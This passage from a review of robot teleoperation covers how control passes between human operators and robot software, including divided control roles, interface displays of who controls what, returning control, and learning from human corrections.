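The papers on learned policies do not test this advice. Zhai and colleagues describe the transfer as rapid, but they mainly report the robots' success rates and how quickly the robots completed tasks. Moletta and colleagues report how well the robots performed after further training and how long the human corrections lasted. Neither set of results includes operator awareness, or even the time from the takeover signal to effective control. Both teams wanted good corrections for training, and an experienced operator can provide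 those whether or not anyone measures their awareness.

### Transferring only what the operator needs

Operators can sometimes take over only part of a robot's work. Sellner and colleagues divided most steps into an action, which moves the robot, and a monitor, which detects when the step has succeeded or failed. The operator or the software could do either part.

The robots' software was good at pushing a beam into a connector but sometimes could not detect whether the beam was in, because the gap between the parts was about as small as the camera system's errors. A person could take over the monitoring, using extra clues in the video, while the software continued to push.

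The roles reversed when the camera robot lost sight of one of the bar codes it used to locate parts. The person aimed the camera, because people could guess where the part was likely to be, whereas the software searched in a fixed grid. The software kept control of the robot's wheels and signalled when it had found the code, because people could not easily tell from the picture.

Dividing the job this way gives each part to the operator or the software, whichever does it better, but the operator has to know exactly which parts are theirs. An operator who thinks they are only aiming the camera will not watch for the wheels to move, and one who thinks the software is monitoring the beam will not notice that it is stuck. A message such as "You: camera. Software: wheels and detection" would be clearer than "shared mode". Sellner's experiment compared whole control strategies, so it does not show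 how much this finer division contributed.

### Confirming who has control

The operator and the software on Chiou's robot came into conflict because both acted as though they should be in control. The BMW driver in the TNO tests may have made the opposite error of believing they had control when they did not.

Standby is a third state, in which the policy has stopped but the operator's commands are not yet getting through. The screen should show it separately, for example as "Arm stopped; waiting for your controller". Otherwise an operator who gets no response may push harder, and the arm could lurch when the connection starts.

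For a planned handover, the software can wait for the operator to confirm the list of functions before it releases the arm. In an emergency, that wait could cause an accident. The draft maritime code requires immediate control, so an emergency override should transfer control first and display the new arrangement straight afterwards. Christensen's operators asked for a permanent display, which supports this, since a busy operator can easily miss a message that appears only at the changeover.

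### Giving control back

Sellner and colleagues found that operators rarely gave control back voluntarily, so their software requested it when an operator's attempt had gone on much longer than usual.

A flaw in the software could prevent an operator from giving a step back. If the software estimated that the person was faster, it would recalculate, reach the same answer and immediately return the step to the person. The team considered letting the operator either require the software to make the next attempt or refuse a step altogether.

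The estimates could also be misleading after a handover. The software counted giving up control as a failure and started timing the new controller from that moment. If the operator did nearly all of a difficult step and the software finished it in 10 seconds, the software recorded a 10-second success for itself. It might then be too likely to attempt the whole step next time.

The robots also had to keep up with what the person had done. When an operator used the crane to hold a connector still, the camera robot kept tracking the crane. Once the camera robot detected that the connector was secure, the other robots moved on to the next step without further instructions. This worked however the operator moved the crane, as long as they completed the expected step. If the operator did another job first, undid earlier work or changed the plan, the robots lost their coordination.

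A learned policy avoids part of this problem. Moletta and colleagues' policy calculates its movements from recent camera images and the arm's position, so it does not depend on a stored list of completed steps. When the operator releases the trigger, the policy starts from the scene as the operator left it. But the network has not changed, so it may repeat the same mistake in the same situation. If the operator's finger slips off the trigger during a correction, control also returns to the policy before the correction is finished.

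The policy improves only after further training. Moletta and colleagues trained one version on 40 complete demonstrations and another on 20 demonstrations plus 20 human corrections. When putting a pen in a box with a camera on the arm, the first version succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and the version trained with corrections succeeded in all 10. With a camera overlooking the scene, the first succeeded in 4 of 10 and the second in 9 of 10. Ten trials per camera are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the version trained with corrections also did better in two other tasks.

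After a takeover, the teleoperator of one of Zhai and colleagues' robots normally finishes the attempt rather than returning control to the policy partway through. The robot then locks, and the floor operator arranges the objects for the next attempt. This gives the policy a clean start and is convenient in a training facility, but nobody is on site to rearrange the scene for a robot on Mars or inside a reactor.

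A robot that has learned to avoid a mistake in future may still have an outdated record of its surroundings. For example, the operator of the battery-changing arm might remove the old battery by hand and put it down on the left, while the software's record still shows it in the socket. Before the arm moves again, the software needs to inspect the bay, compare what it finds with its record and make a new plan. It should then show the operator the next movement, such as "Pick up the new battery from the right", and wait for approval. If the operator has also moved the new battery, they can correct the plan before the gripper goes down.
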